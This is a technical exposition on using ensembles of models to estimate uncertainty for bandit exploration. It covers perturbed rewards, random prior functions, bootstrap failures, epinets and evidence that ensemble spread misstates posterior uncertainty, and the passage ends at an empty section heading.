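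Training M members from scratch takes M times as much computation as training one, although the members can train in parallel (Osband and Van Roy, 2015, *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*). Scoring K actions takes M × K predictions, and computing their mean and spread adds almost nothing. Memory grows with M times the number of parameters, whereas a full covariance matrix grows with the square of that number. At 4 bytes per number, ten members with a million parameters each take 40 megabytes, and the covariance matrix for one such member takes 4 terabytes. Engineers also rarely retrain from scratch in every round. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) continued from the previous weights and took three gradient steps per member, so the computation per round didn't grow with the data.

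### Standard deviation or variance

The bonus uses the standard deviation because it has the same units as the mean. If rewards are in dollars, their variance is in squared dollars, and adding it to the mean can make the agent's choice depend on the currency unit. With the exact posteriors of the two-arm example and β = 1, a variance bonus gives arm A a score of 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64 and arm B a score of 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, so the agent chooses B. If the same rewards are in units of ten dollars, the scores become 0.055 and 0.025, and the agent chooses A. With a standard deviation bonus, it chooses B in both units.

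The variance also shrinks too fast. In this example, an arm's posterior standard deviation after 99 pulls is 0.1 and its variance is 0.01, so a variance bonus would need β = 10 to cover one standard deviation. After 9,999 pulls, it would need β = 100.

The standard-deviation and variance bonuses select the same action when all the means are equal, or when the agent ignores the means and samples wherever its uncertainty is largest, because the action with the largest standard deviation also has the largest variance. For example, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ask a simulated human rater to judge the pair of responses whose predicted preference probability has the largest variance across ensemble members. Ranking by standard deviation would select the same pair. The two bonuses also agree if one action has both the highest mean and the largest spread.

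### The case where the rule is exact

For a linear reward model with normal noise, one can train the ensemble members so that each is an exact draw from the posterior. Lu and Van Roy used this to build ensemble sampling, in which the agent picks one member at random in each round and acts on it. The mean and spread of the same members can also be used to compute an upper confidence bound.

Let each reward be yᵢ = θᵀxᵢ + noise, where xᵢ is the feature vector of the action, θ is unknown and the noise has variance 1. Let the prior for θ be normal with mean 0 and covariance I/λ. Define

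V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the observations. The posterior is then normal with mean θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ and covariance V⁻¹. The vector θ̂ is also the ridge regression estimate, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of θ.

Each member solves a randomised version of this regression. Before the first round, the engineer draws a vector θ̃ⱼ from the prior for member j. Whenever a reward yᵢ arrives, member j gets its own random number ξᵢⱼ with mean 0 and variance 1, which stays fixed from then on. These are the perturbed rewards. The member then minimises

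Σ (yᵢ + ξᵢⱼ − θᵀxᵢ)² + λ‖θ − θ̃ⱼ‖².

The penalty pulls the member toward its own prior draw and not toward zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

θⱼ = V⁻¹(Σ xᵢ(yᵢ + ξᵢⱼ) + λθ̃ⱼ) = θ̂ + V⁻¹Sⱼ, with Sⱼ = λθ̃ⱼ + Σ xᵢξᵢⱼ.

In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026) write each member in this form, which separates the data from the randomness. All members share θ̂ and differ only through Sⱼ.

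The covariance of Sⱼ is easy to find because its terms are independent. The term λθ̃ⱼ has covariance λ² × I/λ = λI, and each xᵢξᵢⱼ has covariance xᵢxᵢᵀ. Their sum is exactly V. The covariance of V⁻¹Sⱼ is therefore V⁻¹VV⁻¹ = V⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. A member's prediction for action x has mean xᵀθ̂ and variance

xᵀV⁻¹x,

just as under the posterior. As M grows, the members' mean and spread approach the posterior mean and standard deviation, and with β = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/t) their score approaches the Bayes-UCB index.

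The two-arm example is a special case with λ = 1 and one feature per arm. Arm A has nine pulls, so its entry in V is 1 + 9 = 10. Its entry in Sⱼ is the sum of ten independent standard normal numbers, one from the prior and nine from the perturbed rewards, so its variance is 10. Dividing the sum by V gives a variance of 10/100 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.316. For arm B, the variance is 2/4 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707. Both standard deviations match the exact values.

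No reward yᵢ appears in Sⱼ, so the spread depends on which actions the agent has taken and on the engineer's random numbers, but not on the rewards. If arm A's nine rewards had all been a hundred times larger, every member's prediction would have moved by the same amount and the spread would still be 0.316. The spread of the exact posterior doesn't depend on the rewards either, as the Gaussian process formula showed. A surprising reward therefore widens neither spread, because both are computed with the noise variance and the form of the model fixed.

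### Conditions on the exact result

The perturbations must have the same variance as the real noise. Suppose the engineer believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and perturbs the rewards by that amount, leaving the rest of the regression unchanged. Arm A's spread falls to 0.18 and arm B's to 0.56, which are 57% and 79% of the correct values. Raising β can correct one of them but not both. If the noise variance σ²(x) depends on the action x, each squared error also needs a weight. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the members still follow the posterior if each squared error has weight 1/σ²(x) and each perturbation has variance σ²(x).

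The agent's choice of actions also causes a problem. Lu and Van Roy proved that the members are independent posterior draws only for a sequence of actions fixed in advance, but in a bandit the members' own predictions determine the actions. Suppose an arm's early perturbations are mostly negative. The members then underestimate the arm's reward, the agent stops pulling it, and no new perturbations arrive to average out the negative ones. An arm with positive perturbations gets more pulls, so its perturbations do average out. The real rewards are subject to the same selection, which Bayes' rule handles correctly, but it doesn't account for noise that the engineer added. The distortion shrinks as the ensemble grows, because the average perturbation is then close to zero.

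This dependence makes regret hard to analyse. Lu and Van Roy gave a regret bound for ensemble sampling when the ensemble itself selects the actions, but Janz and colleagues list its proof as incorrect. Phan and colleagues' guarantee for ensemble sampling relied on the same analysis, so it may need a new proof too. The section on ensemble size covers later proofs, which also determine how many members are enough.

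A linear model with normal noise doesn't need an ensemble, because its posterior can be computed exactly. With d features, updating that posterior takes on the order of d² operations per round, and an ensemble of M members adds about M times that with ordinary matrix multiplication. Lu and Van Roy call the ensemble unwarranted in this setting. The linear case is still useful because an engineer can check any proposed way of training members against the exact posterior.

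### What each source of disagreement contributes

Many ensembles use only the random priors or only the perturbed rewards. By the same arithmetic, with λ = 1, an arm with n pulls has a variance of 1/(n + 1)² from the random priors alone and n/(n + 1)² from the perturbed rewards alone.

| Source of disagreement | Arm never pulled | Arm B, 1 pull | Arm A, 9 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.707 | 0.316 |
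| Random priors and perturbed rewards | 1 | 0.707 | 0.316 |
| Random priors only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Perturbed rewards only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bootstrap resampling only | 0 | 0 | about 0.30 |
| Different starting weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row describes members with the same data and the same penalty toward zero. Ridge regression has a single best solution, which every member reaches no matter where training starts, so the spread is zero for every action and the rule becomes the greedy policy. Without the penalty, the starting weights have a small effect, because gradient descent never changes a weight that the data don't constrain. The members' predictions for an arm therefore keep their initial differences until the agent first pulls it. After one pull, every member fits the observed reward exactly, and the spread for that arm stays at zero.

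Random priors make ensemble members disagree where there is no data, but this disagreement fades too quickly. It shrinks like 1/n in the number of pulls n, whereas the posterior standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, so after nine pulls the disagreement is less than a third of the posterior standard deviation. Dwaracherla and colleagues show that the members' covariance is proportional to the square of the posterior covariance, so the ensemble has much too little spread in directions where little uncertainty remains.

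A wider prior only partly repairs this. Multiplying the scale of the prior draws by √10 gives arm A the correct spread of 0.316, but raises arm B's to 1.58, more than twice the correct value. Choosing the scale that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior gives spreads of 0.24 for A and 1.22 for B, and still leaves a divergence of 0.29. The right scale depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a single scale works if the noise is constant and the data cover all directions equally, though it has to grow with the amount of data. A bandit agent's data don't meet the equal-coverage condition, because the agent deliberately pulls some arms more than others.

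Perturbed rewards alone give nearly the right answer after many pulls, but they provide no information about an arm without data. Leaving out the prior changes the choice even in the two-arm example. With β = 1.335, the scores are 0.94 for A and 0.87 for B, so the agent takes A instead of B.

### Resampling and constant rewards

The bootstrap is the oldest method on this list for making ensemble members disagree. Each member trains on its own data set, drawn with replacement from the original and equal to it in size, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. If arm A's nine rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, the members' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.30, close to the correct value. Unlike the linear-Gaussian recipe, the bootstrap estimates the noise from the data, so the engineer doesn't have to know it beforehand.

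But resampling cannot produce a reward the agent has not observed. Arm B has one reward, so every resample repeats it, and the spread is zero for the arm the agent knows least about. The spread is also zero after nine pulls if all nine rewards are equal.

Osband and Van Roy illustrate the danger with two arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.01. The second gives 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0, so its mean is twice as high. The agent tries each arm once, and 98% of the time the second arm returns 0. Every bootstrap estimate is then 0 for that arm and 0.01 for the first. Because the estimates for each arm are identical, a bonus of β times their spread is 0 for any β, and the agent never tries the better arm again.

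Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2018), in *Garbage In, Reward Out*, turned this failure into a lower bound. They considered an agent that tries two arms with 0-or-1 rewards once each, then draws a fresh bootstrap sample in every round and takes the arm with the higher resampled average. If the better arm has mean μ₁ and the gap is Δ, the regret over T rounds is at least

0.5 (1 − μ₁) Δ (T − 1).

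For means of 0.9 and 0.8, this bound is about 5,000 over a million rounds. Starting with k pulls of each arm replaces (1 − μ₁) with its kth power, which lowers the bound greatly when rewards are frequent but much less when they are rare. With means of 0.2 and 0.1 and ten initial pulls of each arm, the bound is still about 5,400. Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits*, also proved a near-linear lower bound for this kind of bootstrap and found that the right amount of forced exploration makes regret sublinear, but not optimal.

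Artificial data can supply the missing prior. In Osband and Van Roy's simulations of the two arms, agents without artificial data generally failed to learn. Adding one artificial reward per arm, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, led to efficient exploration. The choice among three types of bootstrap made relatively little difference.

For 0-or-1 rewards, artificial data can make the ensemble match the posterior exactly. Each member gives every reward, real or artificial, a random weight from an exponential distribution and predicts the weighted average. Osband and Van Roy show that if the data include *a* artificial ones and *b* artificial zeros, this average is a draw from the posterior under a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. For the earlier arm that returned 0 on all nine pulls, ordinary bootstrap members all predict 0, but with one artificial 1 and one artificial 0, the members' predictions follow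 the exact Beta(1, 10) posterior. The Gaussian formula still scores this arm too low, but that error comes from the formula, not the members.

For every real reward, Kveton and colleagues add *a* artificial rewards of 0 and *a* of 1. With *a* = 1, an arm with mean μ has an expected average of (μ + 1)/3. The arms keep their order, but means of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.633 and 0.600. They proved that regret then grows only logarithmically for 0-or-1 rewards. But the averages no longer estimate the real rewards, so a model trained this way would need correcting before anyone used its predictions for another purpose.

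### Do neural networks follow the linear pattern?

The most extreme result in the table doesn't usually apply to neural networks. Their training loss has many minima, so members with different starting weights usually learn different functions, even from identical data. The spread isn't zero, but nothing in the training ties its size to a prior or to the number of observations.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) compares ensembles of small networks trained on eleven data points evenly spaced from −1 to 1. The target is 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. Members that differ only in their starting weights fit all the points and agree almost everywhere, even far outside the data. Bootstrap members disagree widely to the right because some of their samples omit the rightmost point, but they still agree to the left,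 where all the targets are 0.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the sources more systematically, using a measure that separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. Suppose a network gives a label a probability of one half. If the label is random, ten labels drawn for the same input will almost always be mixed, but if it is fixed and unknown, all ten will be the same. The marginal prediction, which covers a single label, is identical in both cases, while the joint prediction for all ten labels differs. An ensemble can express this difference because each member gives its own probability.

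They first tested ensembles of 100 small networks on artificial classification problems with 100 input dimensions. No ensemble was distinguishable from a single network in marginal predictions. An ensemble whose members had different starting weights made somewhat better joint predictions than a single network, and adding random priors improved them significantly. Resampling added nothing when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they had to use one setting for all problems. With little training data, the ensemble without priors was close to an agent that gives both labels equal probability on every input.

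The ranking changed when the noise varied between inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, resampling gave no advantage over well-tuned priors. Dwaracherla and colleagues then reassigned a quarter of the labels in five of the classes. With these labels, the ensemble with random priors was barely better than the one without, while mild resampling clearly improved joint predictions. This agrees with the linear analysis, in which priors alone cannot capture uncertainty that falls at different rates in different directions. But resampling can also worsen predictions, because each member trains on fewer distinct examples. On the original labels, the ensemble whose members each ignored half the images made worse marginal and joint predictions than the other ensembles.

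Another experiment used Thompson sampling with effectively infinite ensembles on a linear bandit whose four actions had different noise levels. Regret was by far the highest when ensemble members shared the same loss, much lower with random priors, and lowest with random priors and perturbed rewards.

Chen and colleagues report that an earlier method called Bootstrapped DQN performed best on Atari games when its ensemble members trained on identical data and differed only in their starting weights. Different starting weights can therefore be enough for useful exploration in some problems. However, game scores don't measure whether the resulting spread resembles a posterior standard deviation.

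### Perturbed rewards and random prior functions

Lu and Van Roy carried the linear recipe over to neural networks almost unchanged. Each member draws its starting weights θ̃ⱼ from the prior and takes gradient steps on

(1/σ²) Σ (yᵢ + ξᵢⱼ − g(xᵢ; θ))² + (1/σ₀²) ‖θ − θ̃ⱼ‖²,

where g is the network, σ² is the variance of both the noise and the perturbations, and σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight. They tested ensemble sampling on a bandit with 100 actions whose true reward function was a random network with 50 hidden units. It had clearly lower regret than Monte Carlo dropout and than agents that take a random action some fixed or declining share of the time.

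Preference comparisons have no numerical target to add noise to, so the natural counterpart is to resample the comparisons, or randomly reweight them, for each ensemble member. This has the usual weakness of the bootstrap. If the only comparison between two kinds of response favours the first, every member that trains on it learns to favour the first, so the uncertainty still has to come from a prior.

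Osband and colleagues proposed a different way to give a network a prior. Member j predicts

fⱼ(x) = g(x; θⱼ) + pⱼ(x),

where pⱼ is a random prior function, usually a second network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts only θⱼ, but it fits the sum to the data. Suppose pⱼ gives one response 0.8 in the first member and −0.5 in the second, and the observed reward is 0.3. The trainable networks learn −0.5 and 0.8, so both members predict 0.3. For a very different response, the trainable parts have learned nothing that would cancel the prior functions, and the members disagree.

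In a linear model, this is the same as penalizing the weights' distance from a random prior draw. If pⱼ(x) = θ̃ⱼᵀx and the trainable part has weights w, the member's total weights are θ = θ̃ⱼ + w, so the penalty λ‖w‖² equals λ‖θ − θ̃ⱼ‖². An exact posterior still requires perturbed rewards. For neural networks the two methods differ, because adding two networks' outputs isn't the same as adding their weights.

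Osband and colleagues argue for adding the prior function's output to the network's output. A network may have millions of weights but only one output, and a penalty on the weights has an unpredictable effect on the function. Starting weights also have to make training work well, which may conflict with using them as a prior. In their reinforcement learning tests, where actions have delayed effects, ensembles with added prior functions solved much larger problems than ensembles with the weight penalty.

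The prior function has to vary in ways that the trainable network cannot infer from the data. If each pⱼ were a constant, the trainable network would learn from one observation to subtract it everywhere, and the members would agree on every action. A prior function with a small scale leaves too little disagreement, and one with a large scale takes more data to overcome. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' tests, performance wasn't very sensitive to the scale as long as it was roughly right.

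### Sharing a backbone

Training a hundred complete copies of a large language model usually takes too much compute. Osband and Van Roy suggested in 2015 that ensemble members could share their lower layers, and Chen and colleagues used ten output heads on one shared network. In a reward model, the shared part is a large pretrained backbone that turns a prompt and a response into a feature vector. Each head is a small network that turns those features into a reward.

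Asghari and colleagues used a backbone of about nine billion parameters with 100 ensemble heads. A main head predicts the reward, and training it also updates the backbone. Each ensemble member adds two small networks to the main head's features: a fixed random prior function with two hidden layers of 256 units, and a trainable network with two hidden layers of 1,024. Together with the main head, these networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%, whereas a hundred full copies would have had about 900 billion parameters.

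The backbone stays frozen while the member heads train, so the heads cannot disagree about anything the features leave out. Last-layer Laplace approximations have the same limitation, which the section on misreported spread discusses.

All 100 heads also learn from the same choices with the same loss, so their disagreement comes from the prior functions and the starting weights. In a linear model, this would make the spread shrink like 1/n and understate the remaining uncertainty about familiar kinds of response. Query selection would be affected less than a mean-plus-spread score because it depends only on the ranking of the variances, but that ranking would still tilt toward unfamiliar responses. The heads may not follow the linear formula, since they take only a few gradient steps per batch and never train to the exact minimum.

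### Epistemic neural networks

An ensemble with shared layers is really one network with a switch that selects the head. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) generalises this idea. An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where x is the ordinary input and z is an extra input called the epistemic index, which comes from a fixed probability distribution. The agent evaluates the same action with several values of z and treats the variation in the outputs as epistemic uncertainty:

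m(x) = mean of f(x, z) over z, and s(x) = standard deviation of f(x, z) over z.

An ordinary ensemble is the case where z is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to M. In Asghari and colleagues' reward model, z runs from 0 to 100, with 0 for the main head. The exact linear posterior also fits the definition. If L is a matrix with LLᵀ = V⁻¹ and z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then f(x, z) = θ̂ᵀx + xᵀLz has mean xᵀθ̂ and variance xᵀV⁻¹x.

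The last example suggests that a single network could represent infinitely many members. The epinet is a small network built for this purpose. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) defines the combined output as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z).

Here μ is the ordinary network's prediction and φ(x) is a set of features from it, such as those in its last layer. σ_L is trainable, and σ_P is a fixed random function that plays the role of the prior functions. The index z is usually a vector of standard normal numbers. The training signal from the epinet stops at φ(x), so it doesn't change the large network's features.

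*Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) recommends the epinet because ensembles scale poorly to large networks. The epinet's index z can be either normally distributed or a vector with a single 1 in a random position, which gives a finite set of members, as in an ensemble. The features for x stay the same across values of z, so each further value requires only one pass through the small epinet. If the epinet's output has the form a(x)ᵀz, the spread is the length of the vector a(x), so no sampling is needed.

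The form f(x, z) doesn't guarantee a useful spread, because a network whose output never changes with z also has this form, and its spread is zero for every action. The prior function prevents this at the start of training. After that, the spread depends on the same choices as in any other ensemble, including whether each value of z has its own perturbed or reweighted data.

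## When ensemble spread misreports what the model does not know

For a linear reward model with perturbed rewards and random priors, the spread of a large ensemble equals the posterior standard deviation. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because ordinary training does not ensure that the ensemble members are samples from a posterior. How much an error in the spread harms exploration depends on whether the spread has the wrong scale or ranks the actions wrongly.

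### Wrong scale and wrong ranking

Suppose an ensemble's spread is exactly half the posterior standard deviation for every action. In the two-arm example, the spreads would be 0.158 for arm A and 0.354 for arm B instead of 0.316 and 0.707. Doubling β from 1.335 to 2.67 restores both arms' exact scores. An engineer who tunes β by trial and error can make this correction without knowing that the spread was too small.

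Now suppose the spreads are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Arm A has both the higher mean, 0.54 against 0.20, and the larger spread, so it scores higher at every positive β. The agent keeps taking A, although it knows less about B.

A single β corrects the spread only if the ratio of spread to posterior standard deviation is the same for all actions. If the ratio differs, any β will be too large or too small for some actions, even when the spread ranks them correctly by uncertainty. The ratio must also stay constant over time, or the engineer has to retune β as data arrive.

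### Do trained networks sample the posterior?

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make the best-known case that ensembles are Bayesian. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Any practical method approximates this integral with a limited number of parameter settings. Two settings near the same peak of the posterior usually give similar functions, so the second adds little to the average. Separate training runs tend to end in different basins (regions of low loss around different peaks), so they contribute different functions. The variational methods that people usually call Bayesian stay in one basin.

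Wilson and Izmailov compared an ensemble with an almost exact predictive distribution on a small regression problem, using 200 Markov chain Monte Carlo chains to compute the reference. Fifty independently trained networks gave similar uncertainty to the reference in the gaps between clusters of data, where a variational approximation was extremely overconfident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, while drawing more samples from the variational approximation barely helped.

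This is good evidence that ensembles can approximate the average prediction. Wilson and Izmailov write that an accurate predictive distribution doesn't need posterior samples "or even a faithful approximation to the posterior". But an upper confidence bound needs more than a good average, because it depends on how much probability the posterior gives to high rewards.

An ensemble can misstate uncertainty because it gives every member the same weight. Suppose the functions in one basin predict a reward of 0 for some action and those in another predict 1. The posterior gives the first basin 90% of the probability, but training reaches each basin half the time. The posterior mean is then 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, while a large ensemble has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Adding members makes these wrong estimates more precise, because the ensemble converges to the distribution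 of training outcomes, which depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

Accurate predictions on a fixed data set don't guarantee good exploration. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested Thompson sampling with many different approximate posteriors on contextual bandits. Many methods that had worked well in supervised learning underperformed there. One difficulty was that some uncertainty estimates converged too slowly for an agent that has to act while it learns.

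### Very wide networks

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction for x. For infinitely wide networks, this kernel is the same for all random starting weights and stays constant during training. The trained members then follow a Gaussian distribution, which has an exact formula in terms of the kernel. However, *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains that this distribution isn't a Bayesian posterior.

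One noiseless observation is enough to see why. Before training, a member computes some random function f₀. After training on a reward y for action x₁, it predicts

f₀(x) + w (y − f₀(x₁)), with w = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁),

for another action x. Let Θ be 1 for each action with itself and 0.5 between x and x₁, so that w = 0.5. A Gaussian process with kernel Θ would have a posterior variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 at x. The ensemble's variance also depends on a second kernel κ, the covariance of the untrained functions:

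κ(x, x) − 2w κ(x, x₁) + w² κ(x₁, x₁).

If κ equalled Θ, this would be 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the posterior variance. Ordinary starting weights give a different κ. Suppose κ is 0.5 for each action with itself and 0.4 between x and x₁. The ensemble variance is then 0.225 for x, and 0.525 for another action with the same values of Θ but a κ of only 0.1 with x₁. The posterior standard deviation is 0.87 for both actions, while the ensemble standard deviations are 0.47 and 0.72. Both are too small, and raising β can't make them equal because it multiplies both by the same factor.

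He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, repair this by adding a random, untrainable function to each member. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper (2020), this gives the untrained members covariance Θ. In the example, the added function must have covariance Θ − κ. It adds 0.525 to the first action's variance and 0.225 to the second's, bringing both to 0.75.

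The idea resembles the random prior functions of the previous section, except that the trainable network's own kernel determines the covariance of the added function. He and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, their ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones. In experiments with finite networks, these ensembles closely matched the exact posterior predictions where available, and could outperform standard ensembles on unfamiliar inputs.

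The resulting posterior is right only if the Gaussian process with kernel Θ is a sensible prior for the rewards. The limit also assumes that Θ stays fixed during training, but fine-tuning a finite reward model changes its features.

### Variance as a gap in capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, ask what the variance of a plain ensemble does measure. They study random-feature models, which are simple enough to analyse at finite width:

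h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x).

Each of the D features φ(ωᵢ, x) might be max(0, ωᵢᵀx), one unit of a neural network. The vectors ωᵢ are random, and training changes only the weights θᵢ. The models are overparameterised, with more features than the N observations, so they can fit the data exactly in many ways. Training with the weights starting at zero selects the exact fit with the smallest weights. All ensemble members train on the same data and differ only in their random features.

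The argument has three steps:

1. As a single model's width D grows without limit, its prediction converges to h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. The kernel k(x, x′) is the average product of a feature's values at x and x′. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process without noise.
2. If D stays fixed and the number of members grows instead, their average converges to the same function h∞. Dern and colleagues prove this for features without heavy tails whose values at the data points form a full-rank matrix.
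3. The ensemble variance is the expected squared distance between a member and the average. Since the average is h∞, the variance equals E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²].

The spread therefore measures how far a member's prediction is from the one it would make with infinitely many features, but doesn't directly measure how much the prediction would change with more data. The proof is for training without a weight penalty, but Dern and colleagues also show that a small penalty changes the averages only slightly.

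There is one case where the usual reading survives. If the features are Gaussian, the ensemble variance is

s²(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1),

where s²(x) is the Gaussian process posterior variance for noiseless data. The fraction is the same for every action, so the ensemble ranks actions by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does, and β can correct the scale.

Even in this case, no single β stays correct for long. If the rewards came from a Gaussian process with kernel k, yᵀK⁻¹y would average N, the number of observations. With 6 observations, the spread would be about 0.18 times the posterior standard deviation with 200 features and 0.12 times with 400. Doubling all the rewards would also double the spread but leave the posterior variance unchanged.

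Gaussian features have this property because a feature's value at a new action x is a linear function of its values at the data points plus a remainder that is independent of those values. Moving to a different x therefore changes the remainder only in size, which s(x) measures. The same split applies to the unit max(0, ωᵀx), but the values at enough data points can determine ω and therefore the remainder. The ensemble variance then depends on x in a more complicated way.

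Ensemble variance can misrank actions by their uncertainty. Dern and colleagues give a small counterexample with one observation and one feature. Two actions have the same posterior variance, but the ensemble variance is 12.5/9 = 1.39 times that value for one action and 12.5/16 = 0.78 times for the other. The first action's ensemble standard deviation is therefore a third larger, even though the posterior is equally uncertain about both. They also simulated 20,000 models with 200 features and 6 data points, and the ensemble variance differed substantially from the posterior variance across the input range.

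Random-feature models are only a proxy for neural networks, but there is some evidence that the result carries over. Dern and colleagues cite experiments in which Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single classifier four times as wide, and found that the two models' predictions were strongly correlated input by input. Dern and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on 12,000 housing records, and found that ensembles came much closer to a single large network once their members were overparameterised. However, two large ensembles resembled each other more than either resembled a single large network. This didn't fit the theory, and may have happened because large networks are less stable to train.

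The result doesn't cover ensembles with random priors or perturbed rewards, because it assumes that the features are the only source of randomness. Suppose each member also has a random prior function pⱼ with covariance k. An infinitely wide member then predicts

pⱼ(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − pⱼ(X)),

where pⱼ(X) contains the prior function's values at the data points. The variance of this prediction is s²(x), exactly the posterior variance, although an infinitely wide member has no gap in capacity left. Perturbed rewards also keep infinitely wide members apart. Dern and colleagues' theorem is therefore a strong objection to ensembles that differ only in their starting weights. In finite networks with added priors or noise, the capacity gap is still there as one more source of variance, so it can distort the spread but doesn't account for all of it.

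### Larger models disagree less

If ensemble spread measures missing capacity, it should shrink as models grow. Kirsch (2024) reported this pattern in image classifiers in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* and called it epistemic uncertainty collapse. He measured disagreement by the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of ensemble member, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

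Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. The groupings ranged from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less with each other on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on. Averaging alone explains some of this drop, since the average of twelve independent predictions has only 1/√12, or 29%, of the standard deviation of one.

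Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and widened their hidden layers by factors of up to 64. Accuracy stayed stable, but disagreement among the networks fell on digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing.

Kirsch also measured how well the disagreement separated clothing from digits using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen digit. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same number leaves it unchanged. It rose slightly with width, so in this case the collapse affected the scale far more than the ranking, and a larger β could have made up for much of it. An agent that kept the β of a smaller model would have explored too little.

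The ranking doesn't always hold. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had run the same kind of experiment, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Kirsch proposes that a wide network already averages over many smaller networks inside it. To test this, he extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by training masks that select some of its weights. The sub-networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This is consistent with his explanation but doesn't establish it, as Kirsch acknowledges, especially since the training rewarded masks for differing from each other.

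He also takes neural tangent kernel theory to imply that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. That is true if they all start from the same function, as Dern and colleagues' models do. With ordinary random initialization, *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* gives a Gaussian distribution of trained functions, so the networks may still disagree.

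### Graph networks

Graph neural networks make predictions for the nodes of a graph, such as the sensors on a road system, by repeatedly combining each node's information with its neighbours'. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight data sets. The members of each ensemble started from different random initialisations, with no added priors or noise.

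The clearest failure was in predicting traffic speeds. The table gives the root mean squared error of the predictions and the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the true values and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Same normal distribution everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
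| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline, but its uncertainty estimates were much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at nodes in its training data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the data. Traffic speeds vary smoothly along roads, which suits a Gaussian process, but the variational Bayesian network also beat the baseline, using the same kind of architecture as the ensemble.

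On the other data sets, ensembles usually did slightly better than a single network. Vieira and colleagues calculated that ensembles assign about 20% more likelihood to test data than single models do in standard computer vision benchmarks. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a maximum of roughly 14%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results.

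Most of these gains came from better average predictions. For regression, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the noise variance of one randomly chosen member, ignoring the members' disagreement. This did nearly as well as the full ensemble on two of three data sets. The members' disagreement was far smaller than their estimates of the noise, whereas an earlier vision study found epistemic variance about five times as large as noise variance. The members also agreed on test data from a different distribution, where their errors grew, so their agreement does not seem to mean that little was left to learn, though it may in other ensembles.

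Vieira and colleagues link the agreement to smoothing. If every member matches the training data and changes little between neighbouring nodes, the members can't differ much at nodes close to the data. For an exact fit, they prove that

total epistemic variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ.

Here ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions over the graph, E_min is the lowest roughness of any function that fits the data, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. If the members are barely rougher than the smoothest possible fit, their predictions can differ only slightly.

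The members had different weights. Averaging those weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that different weights had produced nearly the same function. So separate random starts don't guarantee that members will learn different functions. The smoothing argument is specific to graphs, however, and doesn't predict how much language reward models will agree.

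### Members that share a mistake

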